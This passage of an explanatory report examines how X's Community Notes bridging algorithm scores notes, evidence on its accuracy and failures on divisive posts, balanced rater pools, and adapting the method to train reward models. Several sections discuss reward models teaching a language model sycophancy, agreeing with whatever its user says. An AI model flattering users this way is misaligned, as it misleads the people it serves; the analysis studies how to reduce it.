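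Their formula also applies to a larger version of the example with the same 90:10 split and as many notes as raters. In this version, a quarter of the notes are like A, a quarter like B, a quarter like C, and a quarter appeal only to the right. Equal penalties would move the centre 82% of the way to the average rater and give note B a common score of 0.33. An intercept penalty five times as heavy would move the centre 43% of the way and give B a score of 0.17. A note that appealed only to the right would then score −0.17, though it is just as one-sided as B.

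The heavier intercept penalty thus protects the smaller camp in this example, but it relies on the assumption that neither side writes better notes. As the penalty grows, the centre approaches the point where common scores are unrelated to viewpoint. If one side did write better notes, the algorithm would attribute part of the difference in quality to viewpoint.

These proofs assume that the model describes raters correctly and that everyone rates every note. The second assumption is far from true on X. In simulations with noisy ratings, the centre still followed the average rater roughly as predicted, even when raters could only choose "helpful" or "not helpful". Gamba and colleagues have not yet tested the result on real Community Notes data.

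If it does hold there, the scores depend on who takes part and whose ratings count. Contributors volunteer, and most rate notes they come across while using X, so a post's audience affects who judges its notes. The 2022 algorithm dropped raters whose ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, along with authors whose notes had scored poorly. These filters removed about half of the raters. Excluding people who often disagree with the outcome could move the average rater further towards the larger camp.

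The pool of raters can also change over time. In September 2022, the programme began requiring new contributors to build a record of ratings that matched the final outcomes before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the factors from public data and found that the share of raters on the majority side rose from 58.4% before the change to 63.1% after it. They think some raters began to conform, based partly on finding that the factors of people who had joined before the rule shifted more than those of newcomers. The before-and-after comparison is inexact because each fit sets its own centre.

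The choice of centre matters less for the notes that X publishes than for the most divisive ones. Moving the centre by $c$ changes a note's score by $c f_n$, which is zero for a note that both camps rate alike. A published note's factor $f_n$ must be below 0.5 in absolute value, so moving the centre by 0.3 would change its score by less than 0.15. That could still determine whether X publishes a note with a score close to the 0.40 threshold.

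## How well has this method worked in fact-checking?

Researchers have tested parts of Baxter's claim that opposed raters agree on a note only when it is very accurate, by examining whether the selected notes are true and whether people on both sides accept them.

### Twitter's own tests

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors, about 7,400 in December 2021 and 15,900 in April 2022. Everyone saw a tweet that a contributor had called misleading. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only the tweet and others to see it with a note. They then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's claim. A third group saw the note and said how helpful it was.

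In April, 64% of people found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. At least 70% of each party either found the notes helpful or had no opinion, so a good part of the Republicans in that group had no opinion. Bridging still helped most with the more sceptical party. In the December survey, Republicans rated its selections about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

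The notes also made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim. In December, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In April the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. The April figure is probably the better guide, because the team had used the December results to choose its algorithm, and results used that way tend to overstate how well the chosen algorithm works. However, notes made little difference to the answers when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate. The researchers suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

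In a later experiment, Twitter randomly withheld notes from some people during their normal use of the site. People who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than those who didn't.

These are good results for persuasion across party lines, but they are not evidence that the notes were true. The surveys measured belief in the tweet's claim, and a false note on a true tweet could lower that belief too.

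### Are the displayed notes accurate?

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. It also cites an early comparison in which Birdwatch contributors agreed with professional fact-checks significantly more often than they disagreed.

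The COVID-19 result is impressive, but medical research gives checkers a firmer standard than they would have for many political claims. The result also doesn't show how much bridging contributed to accuracy, since many of the notes that never appeared might have been accurate too.

Some of the accuracy probably comes from the sources that contributors use. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. About 96% of the notes with enough ratings to analyse contained a link, most often to a news outlet. Only 3.5% of notes cited a professional fact-checker, but in the United States those notes were displayed 21% of the time, well above the average. The rate was 27% for right-leaning contributors and 18% for left-leaning ones. Left-leaning contributors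 wrote most of these notes, so raters may find a fact-check more convincing when it comes from someone less likely to cite one.

### Few notes appear, and many appear late

By March 2025, X had displayed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters had jointly rejected another 3%, and the remaining 85% were undecided. Using data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the displayed share at about 10% and find that it has mostly been falling since May 2024. Users can also request a note on a post, but only 17% of posts with at least five requests ever received one that X displayed.

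Notes are also slow to appear. In early 2025, the median displayed note appeared 4 hours 47 minutes after its author submitted it and 15 hours 17 minutes after the post. According to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, posts receive about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours. More than half of displayed notes missed the 12-hour window. X's newer scoring model, which needs fewer ratings, may have reduced the delay since then.

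The supply of notes depends on a fairly small group. About 40,000 people write a note in a typical month, and since 2024 the most productive 1% of authors have written 36% of the notes rated helpful. The share of new authors still writing a year after their first note also fell, from 40% of those who started in the second half of 2023 to 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could not establish that people are more likely to write again if their first note is displayed. They compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for display with those whose notes scored just below it, since these authors should be similar in other respects. AI accounts have added to the supply of notes since late 2025, but R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that their notes need the same approval from human raters.

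### What happens on the most divisive posts?

In the simplified two-camp example, the two camps' ratings must average 0.90 for a note to reach the 0.40 threshold. Even if everyone on the left finds a correction helpful, at least 80% of the right must agree. A camp that mostly rejects a correction can therefore block it, however good the evidence is.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

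| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. *Two Fault Lines* reports a similar pattern in data from June 2026, using keywords to sort notes by topic. X had displayed 27% of notes about scams but 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza.

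Low rates alone do not show that bridging suppresses accurate notes, because people might write worse notes about elections. A case from Los Angeles gives better evidence because the facts were easy to check. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that spread after the city's primary on June 2. Posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated news feed had added the votes for one group of candidates a minute before those for Pratt's group. He had gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. County records confirmed this, and a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration called the rumour false.

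DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour and eight defended it, but X displayed none of them. A tracking tool classified nearly all of the 60 notes as lacking consensus rather than lacking enough ratings. The consensus rule thus kept false notes off the posts, but readers saw the rumour without a correction.

DiResta suspects that committed partisans blocked the corrections. She worked from the notes and their final status, so she could not see which camp had rejected them or why, and some raters may have objected to the wording. She chose the case because the system had failed, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, based on more than a year of data, similarly concludes that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes, but that the system is often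 slow and handles polarizing content poorly.

X may correct one side more often than the other even though it requires agreement from both camps, and it should if one side posts more false claims. In the United States, X displayed notes on 12.9% of right-leaning accounts' posts that had proposed notes, compared with 8.3% for left-leaning accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn against reading much into this gap because they could examine only posts that were still online. Users had deleted 33% of the posts with displayed notes but only 15% of the others. If people on the left deleted corrected posts more readily, that could explain part of the difference.

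### Do contributors rate honestly?

Because one camp can block notes, the system is also vulnerable to organized groups. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and notes and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes and was highly sensitive to rater bias. How serious this is on X depends on whether real raters behave like the simulated ones.

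The September 2022 rule that newcomers must match final outcomes may also give ordinary contributors a reason to misreport their opinions. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who wants both to be honest and to match the expected outcome. If $s$ is the rater's own judgement and $m$ is the outcome the rater expects, the rating is

$$a = w\,s + (1-w)\,m.$$

The weight on honesty, $w$, is smaller for more controversial notes. Suppose a rater thinks a note deserves 1 but expects it to end up at 0. She rates it 0.8 if $w = 0.8$ and 0.4 if $w = 0.4$. The researchers prove that when raters behave this way, the estimated common score is wrong for at least some notes, even with unlimited ratings.

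Several changes after the rule took effect fit this model. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well the notes matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Among raters from the smaller camp, the share of ratings given to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

The results suggest conformity but do not prove it, because other changes happened close to the introduction of the new rule. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, within weeks of the rule, and the company then opened the programme to many more people. It had also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time.

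Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they match the outcome. Their method first fits the usual model and measures $\sigma_u^2$, the average squared difference between rater $u$'s actual and predicted ratings. It then fits the model again, weighting rater $u$'s ratings by $1/\sigma_u^2$. A rater who often disagrees with the majority keeps her influence as long as her viewpoint explains the disagreement.

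On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from ratings that were already fairly easy to predict. Better predictions also don't necessarily mean that the algorithm selects more accurate notes.

### Should some raters count for more?

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* argues that weighting raters by predictability favours the wrong people, because someone who always votes with his party is very predictable. If his typical error is 0.1, and that of a moderate who considers each note on its merits is 0.3, he gets nine times her weight. The researchers calculated similar weights from ratings made in the six months before the 2024 American election, and found that the weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from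 the political centre.

Their alternative adds one number for each rater to the standard model:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + q_u\, i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The new number, $q_u$, measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the common score once viewpoint is accounted for. The standard algorithm sets it to 1 for everyone. Here it is lower for people who vote purely by party or at random, so their ratings have less effect on a note's common score. Most people stay close to 1, but the lowest 10% have less than 0.79 of the standard influence and the lowest 1% less than 0.48. The trait seems to be real, because when the researchers split each person's ratings randomly in half and estimated a simpler version of $q_u$ from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings.

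The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same precision. But the researchers measured precision by how close an early score came to the same model's later score, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also do well. They therefore tested the new model on artificial data in which they knew each note's true quality. When 30% of the raters ignored quality, its error was about a quarter lower than the standard model's. This supports the method, though the researchers generated the data from the new model's own assumptions.

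They also simulated attacks in which groups of 10 to 80 raters from one side gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The attacks still moved the notes' scores, but 8–39% less than under the standard model.

The model still has no outside check on the truth. A rater who notices an error that both camps have missed will disagree with the common score and may lose influence. Because raters gain influence by following the common score, a strategic rater has a reason to predict it, which could bring back some of the conformity that Alimohammadi and colleagues want to remove.

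### Is one viewpoint axis enough?

Left and right may not be the only important division between raters. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the basic Community Notes model to 213 million ratings, then added a second viewpoint factor for each rater and note. On more recent ratings held back for testing, the second factor reduced the prediction error from 0.309 to 0.290, or 6%, while a third factor hardly helped.

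The first axis looks like the usual left-right divide. The researchers interpret the second, on which notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are furthest from the centre, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second axis did not just reflect which topics people rated, they estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate those notes. The second axis improved these predictions more than the first did.

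The researchers found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on this second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note can evidently satisfy both political camps and still not be displayed because people who distrust institutions, or people who trust them, reject it.

Adding a second factor would not by itself get these notes displayed, because their common scores were low in both versions of the model. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which would hide even more notes, or across only one, which would let through notes that a large group rejects.

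The case for two axes isn't settled. The researchers had no direct measure of trust, and part of the second axis may reflect differences between regions or languages. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* argues for one axis because most raters judge under 1% of notes, so extra factors may mostly fit noise. It also notes that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But politicians vote under party pressure, and ordinary raters may divide in more ways.

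### When does agreement show that a note is accurate?

Agreement is most informative when one camp would prefer the note to be wrong. Suppose a note corrects a right-wing politician. Say the left approves of 95% of such notes when they are accurate and 80% when they are not, while the right approves of 30% and 3%. If the two camps judge independently, approval from both is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.03} \approx 12$$

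times as likely for an accurate note as for an inaccurate one. A note that began with even odds of being accurate would now have a 92% chance. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the right, whose approval is ten times as likely if the note is accurate. The left's approval is only 1.2 times as likely, because it approves of most such notes anyway.

Agreement between the two camps is weak evidence that a note is accurate when neither has much reason to check it, or when both share a misconception. If each camp approves of 80% of accurate notes and 70% of inaccurate ones, approval by both raises a note's chance of being accurate from 50% to only 57%.

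Even a motivated camp has to be able to check the claim, which is easier for a vote count than for an anonymous source's account of a private meeting. Its members also have to rate honestly, since approval from people who are just predicting the outcome adds little. Finally, the camps have to be divided on something relevant to the claim. If the left-wing and right-wing raters of a vaccine note all distrust health agencies, they could agree on a false note because none of them has a reason to challenge it.

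A lack of agreement is much weaker evidence about a note's accuracy than agreement is. In the first example, the camps fail to agree on about 72% of accurate notes and 98% of inaccurate ones, so a note that started with a 50% chance of being accurate still has a 42% chance after they fail to agree. On a divisive subject, most accurate notes would stay hidden, along with nearly all the inaccurate ones.

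## Does a politically balanced pool of raters solve the problem?

Community Notes has to correct for viewpoint because its raters are volunteers who choose what to rate. A company that pays its raters could instead recruit equal numbers from each side and average their ratings, without estimating viewpoint factors. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on news articles, where they can compare the crowd's judgement with that of professional fact-checkers.

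### What balance cancels

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, treat a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset common to the rater's group, and the individual rater's noise. Suppose the left's average rating of an item is off by $b_L$ and the right's by $b_R$. Split these into a shared error $c = (b_L+b_R)/2$ and an opposed error $d = (b_L-b_R)/2$. If a share $p$ of the pool is on the left, the average rating is

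$$\text{truth} + c + (2p-1)\,d + \text{noise}.$$

When $p = 0.5$, the opposed error disappears. The noise shrinks as the pool grows, but the shared error stays the same whatever the pool's size or balance. For example, suppose an article deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale of how misleading it is, but left-wing raters give it 6.5 on average and right-wing raters give it 4.5. A large pool that is 70% left-wing would rate it 5.9. A large balanced pool would rate it 5.5, which is still half a point too high, and adding more raters would not change that.

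A balanced pool therefore helps counter slant in a reward model, because the two sides pull in opposite directions, but it does much less to counter sycophancy. In the earlier example based on the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a balanced pool still taught the model to agree with its user if the raters leaned towards the asker or judged their own prompts.

### Why two studies of balanced crowds disagree

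Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to judge 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each person read only the headline and opening lines of 20 of them. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article and often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 on political ones.

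Small, politically balanced crowds did about as well. When people could see who had published an article, the average rating from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 correlated at 0.66. Ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90. However, Resnick and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings varies less than one fact-checker's rating. The crowd was slightly worse than another fact-checker at predicting a single fact-checker's ratings.

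Political balance contributed little to the crowd's success. Crowds of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced crowds of 26 did. Most of the improvement over individual raters seems to have come from averaging out noise. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did. They may have judged the articles more accurately, or they may have shared some of the fact-checkers' errors. These explanations can't be separated using the study's data because its only standard of truth was the fact-checkers' judgments.

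*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers collected 135 popular stories from low-quality news sites and had professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judge each one within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox*, two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), report that politically balanced crowds matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached only 64%.

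Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the results differ because their stories all came from unreliable sites, their participants received whole articles, and the stories were new. Many of the articles in the other study were months or years old, so the facts were better established.

Resnick and colleagues reused most of the articles from both studies. Measured against journalists, lay raters did about as well on one collection as on the other, so the choice of articles probably explains little of the difference between the studies. Reading the whole article did not seem to hurt their performance. But these raters saw the stories weeks or months after publication, so timing remains a plausible explanation. Chance is another, because with 135 articles a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

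If timing is the main reason, a balanced pool would judge answers about an old controversy better than answers about this week's news.

### Asking raters to look for evidence first

Resnick and colleagues mainly tested whether raters judge better after doing some research. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading it was after only reading it. A second set of raters also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third set reviewed links the second set had submitted, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives.

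| | Read only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Same correlation, political articles from the Facebook set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of research, searching separately and reading shared links, brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together. Shared links produced the closest agreement overall, but large panels that used them predicted journalists' ratings less well than large panels whose members had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same links made the same mistakes. If so, averaging their ratings removed less of the error, even though the two sides agreed more.

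Raters who searched were paid $1 per rating instead of $0.50, but about half as many were needed to match one journalist. More people dropped out or failed the qualifying test when the task included a search, so part of the improvement may have come from the remaining raters being more careful. On the articles from the Godel study, searching did not increase agreement between liberals and conservatives.

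Searching online to check a false story can also make people more likely to believe it, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. A developer who wanted labellers to check political claims would probably need to control the quality of the sources they found, while still letting them search independently.

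### Training models on liberal and conservative ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with AI models, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

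The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on liberals' ratings and on conservatives' ratings, with equal numbers of each. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge scored models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Their toxicity scores did not differ significantly.

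A developer's choice of raters can therefore affect a model's behaviour, though here the effect was small and limited to the quality that people had rated. People within each political group also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, liberals scored 0.39 for their toxicity ratings and conservatives 0.33.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect. They used five versions of the same data to train models to be less toxic. More negative numbers mean a larger reduction in toxicity.

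| How the researchers treated disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The version that kept only unanimous ratings had little to train on, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both leave one label per answer. Averaging did better, perhaps because it keeps some information about how strongly the minority felt. In a separate test, five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than ratings simplified to "agree" or "disagree".

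These results do not show that a balanced pool makes a model less sycophantic. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, and a model could improve on both while agreeing with everything its user said about politics. Their pool as a whole was also not balanced, since only 19% of participants placed themselves on the conservative side. The weak preference for agreement in Community Alignment is not good evidence for diverse pools either, because that dataset differs from others in too many ways to isolate the effect of diversity.

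### Quotas and weights

A developer with a lopsided pool can select a balanced panel from it or give more weight to the people it lacks. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared the two. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated models' answers in their own conversations. For the quota version, a lottery picked 145 raters who matched the American population on seven characteristics, and the researchers discarded everyone else's ratings. For the weighted version, they kept all the raters and minimized

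$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i\, L_i(\theta),$$

where $k$ is the panel size, $\pi_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection in the lottery, and $L_i$ is the model's average loss on that rater's choices. People from scarce groups have a higher chance of selection and so count for more.

The researchers judged the trained models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative American panel. The quota version consistently ranked first, and the weighted version beat training on the unadjusted pool. The quota version's lead over the weighted version is a little odd, because the weighted loss equals the quota loss averaged over all possible quota panels. The researchers trained on only one of those panels, so the lead may be partly due to chance. The seven characteristics included religion and education but not politics. Because participants rated their own conversations, neither method would remove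 their preference for answers that agreed with them.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler method, which weights each group by its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. They tested it with simulated raters who judged whether tweets were offensive. Half the raters were more easily offended than the rest. When the pool had too few of the easily offended raters, the researchers duplicated those raters' labels. The model's predicted probabilities then matched the population's views about as well as if the pool had been representative. Duplicating labels hardly improved the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no decisions, though, and it did not reliably help with hate speech, which was rare in the data.

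Accurate probabilities matter more for a reward model than they might for a filter, because the Bradley-Terry model turns the share of choices directly into a score.

However, weighting cannot make up for having too few raters on one side. Suppose a developer has $n$ raters, a share $p$ of them on one side, and weights them to give each side half the influence. By a standard approximation from survey research, they are equivalent to $4np(1-p)$ evenly divided raters. A hundred raters split 70:30 are equivalent to about 84. Split 95:5, they are equivalent to only 19, and each of the five in the minority has 19 times the influence of someone in the majority. If those five are unusual for their side, weighting will amplify their unusual views.

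### A different panel for each question

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a system that lets a developer choose the panel after collecting the ratings. The system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives, and the system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their votes and combines the results. The developer can vary the composition by subject, for example by balancing the jury by faith for a question about religion and by party for a question about taxes.

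The test used about 107,000 social media comments, which people had rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity. A model with no information about the rater was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's groups, including political affiliation, reduced the error to 0.81, and learning about each individual reduced it to 0.61. Group labels therefore provided less than a third of the improvement. A jury of six conservatives could give quite different verdicts depending on which six the system drew, which is one reason it draws many juries.

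When 18 content moderators designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The choice of jury therefore matters, and it has no neutral default. The method also predicts jurors' votes, so it needs enough ratings from each kind of person to predict them well. Gordon and colleagues did not use the method to train a reward model.

### What filtering loses

Developers can also drop the comparisons that raters disagree about. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, left out items with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored them and found that raters disagreed on 24% of the pairs, and on 39% in a second dataset. Most disputes were about things such as length, format or an ambiguous request, so filtering out the disputed pairs as errors would mostly remove differences in taste.

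*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested how rater agreement affects reward models for text summaries. A reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement predicted people's choices better than one trained only on those with the highest agreement, and one trained only on those with the lowest did worst. Pairs that everyone agrees on are often easy, so a model learns less from them. But the high-agreement model better tracked whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Keeping only high-agreement comparisons might therefore be reasonable for factual errors but harmful for subtler judgements of quality.

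On political questions, filtering can make slant worse. In the earlier pool, 70% of raters were left-wing, and each rater picked their own side's answer 80% of the time. If three randomly chosen raters from that pool judge each comparison independently, the result depends on how the developer uses their votes.

| Treatment | Left-leaning answer wins | Its lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 62% | 0.49 |
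| Take the majority of the three | 68% | 0.74 |
| Keep only unanimous comparisons | 81% | 1.47 |
| Weight the two sides equally | 50% | 0 |

Unanimous votes are usually unanimous for the larger camp, so keeping only those comparisons triples its lead.

Even in a balanced pool, filtering out comparisons on which the two sides disagree would discard much of the evidence in favour of balanced answers. For example, if the PARETO participants had chosen between the liberal argument and the balanced answer, the two sides would often have disagreed, and the filter would have removed those comparisons. The reward model would then have to score political answers using what it had learned from other subjects.

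Keeping the disputed comparisons is not enough, though. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favoured one answer on disputed pairs even when trained on every rater's choice.

### Which sides should be equal?

To balance a pool of raters, a developer has to know which groups to balance. Party is the obvious choice in the United States, but members of the same party can hold different positions on an issue and differ in how much they trust institutions. A pool balanced by party could therefore be badly unbalanced on vaccines. Asking raters for their position on each issue would help.

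The developer also has to decide whether balance means equal numbers from each side or the same proportions as the public. If 80% of people support a policy, a pool split evenly between supporters and opponents gives each opponent four times the influence of each supporter. Matching the public would let the majority's preferences dominate.

Allen and colleagues warn that their results come from a country with two camps of roughly equal size, and that elsewhere a majority could rate false claims about a minority as true. With three equal camps, two that share an error outvote the third. If two camps rate an answer one point too high and the third rates it one point too low, the average is still a third of a point too high. The German participants in the study by Ali and colleagues supported at least seven parties, and there is no obvious rule for how many raters to recruit from each party's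 supporters.

Raters may also lie about their politics, especially if a company pays more for a group it has trouble recruiting. If two left-wing raters in the 95:5 pool claimed to be conservative, they would be two of the seven supposed conservatives and hold 29% of that side's influence. Allen and colleagues expect little deliberate distortion from paid raters, since most people do not care much about politics and coordinated groups cannot choose what they rate. They also think any bias would be roughly equal on both sides and cancel out. These assumptions are plausible for paid surveys, but less so if raters know they are shaping a chatbot that millions will consult about an election.

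Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000, or roughly 22 cents per rating. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per preference, having ten raters judge each of 10,000 political comparisons would cost at least $100,000, and more if the raters had to search for evidence. A large developer could afford that for contested questions, though not for every prompt in its training data.

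## Can the Community Notes method train a reward model?

A developer who cannot recruit a balanced pool of raters could instead correct for raters' viewpoints, as Community Notes does. With a few changes, its formula could be used to train a reward model. In theory, this would remove the slant from a lopsided pool, but not any bias that the two camps share.

### Two numbers for each answer

Community Notes estimates a common score and a viewpoint factor for each note from that note's own ratings. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so its neural network would need to predict both numbers from the text. If people rate answers on a scale, the predicted rating from rater $u$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

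$$\hat s_u(x,y) = \mu + i_u + c_\theta(x,y) + f_u\, g_\theta(x,y).$$

Here $c_\theta$ is the answer's common score and $g_\theta$ is its viewpoint factor. As in Community Notes, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity and $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint factor.

Most preference data record choices between two answers instead of ratings. Suppose the log-odds that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ equal the difference between the ratings that person would give them. Subtracting one predicted rating from the other gives

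$$\hat s_u(x,a) - \hat s_u(x,b) = (\mu - \mu) + (i_u - i_u) + \Delta c + f_u\,\Delta g,$$

where $\Delta c$ and $\Delta g$ are $a$'s common score and viewpoint factor minus $b$'s. The rater's generosity cancels, because a generous person is generous to both answers. This leaves

$$\Pr_u(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\Delta c + f_u\,\Delta g\big).$$

If every $f_u$ were zero, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The only extra information training needs is who made each choice. After training, the developer would discard the viewpoint term and use $c_\theta$ to reward the language model.

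Now put left-wing raters at $f_u = -1$ and right-wing raters at $f_u = +1$, and leave out any penalties. Let $L$ and $R$ be the log-odds with which each camp prefers $a$. Then $L = \Delta c - \Delta g$ and $R = \Delta c + \Delta g$, so

$$\Delta c = \frac{L+R}{2}, \qquad \Delta g = \frac{R-L}{2}.$$

The size of each camp does not affect the result. If raters pick their own side's answer 80% of the time, the log-odds of picking the left-leaning answer are 1.39 for raters on the left and −1.39 for raters on the right. The two answers therefore get the same common score, even if 70% of raters are on the left.

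The table compares the two kinds of reward model from the earlier example. Each cell shows how far the answer that agrees with the user leads, first on left-wing prompts and then on right-wing ones.

| Who rates the answers | Ordinary reward model | Common score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate raters, 70% left | +0.49, −0.49 | 0, 0 |
| Separate raters, 50% left, all lean towards the asker | +0.32, +0.32 | +0.50, +0.50 |
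| Separate raters, 70% left, all lean towards the asker | +0.83, −0.14 | +0.50, +0.50 |
| Authors rate their own prompts | +1.39, +1.39 | Not determined by the data |

The common score removes the slant in every row with separate raters. But when all raters lean towards the asker by 0.5, it passes on the whole 0.5, while an ordinary reward model with a balanced pool passes on only 0.32. The ordinary model averages the two camps' choices, so their disagreement dilutes the bias they share. Bridging separates out that disagreement, which leaves the shared bias undiluted. Bridging would therefore be slightly worse than an ordinary model with a balanced pool for a developer worried about sycophancy from raters who want to please.

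These results also depend on placing the centre of the viewpoint axis midway between the camps, and ratings alone can't locate that midpoint. If the centre were instead placed at the average rater in the pool that is 70% left, the left-leaning answer's lead would rise from zero to 0.55, slightly more slant than the ordinary model has. X can't easily avoid this problem, but a company that pays its raters can ask for their political positions and fix their viewpoint factors at −1 and +1. The method then amounts to training one reward model on each camp's choices and averaging the two.

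### An average can still favour a divisive answer

When raters use a scale, the common score is the average of the two camps' mean ratings, apart from a constant. That average gives both camps equal influence, but an answer can score well even when they disagree about it. Suppose liberals rate one answer 0.9 and conservatives rate it 0.5, for an average of 0.70. If liberals rate another answer 0.69 and conservatives rate it 0.68, its average is 0.685, so the divisive answer scores higher.

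The same problem arises when raters choose between two answers. If 80% of the left and 30% of the right prefer a divisive answer to a balanced one, the divisive answer leads by $(1.39 - 0.85)/2 = 0.27$ in average log-odds.

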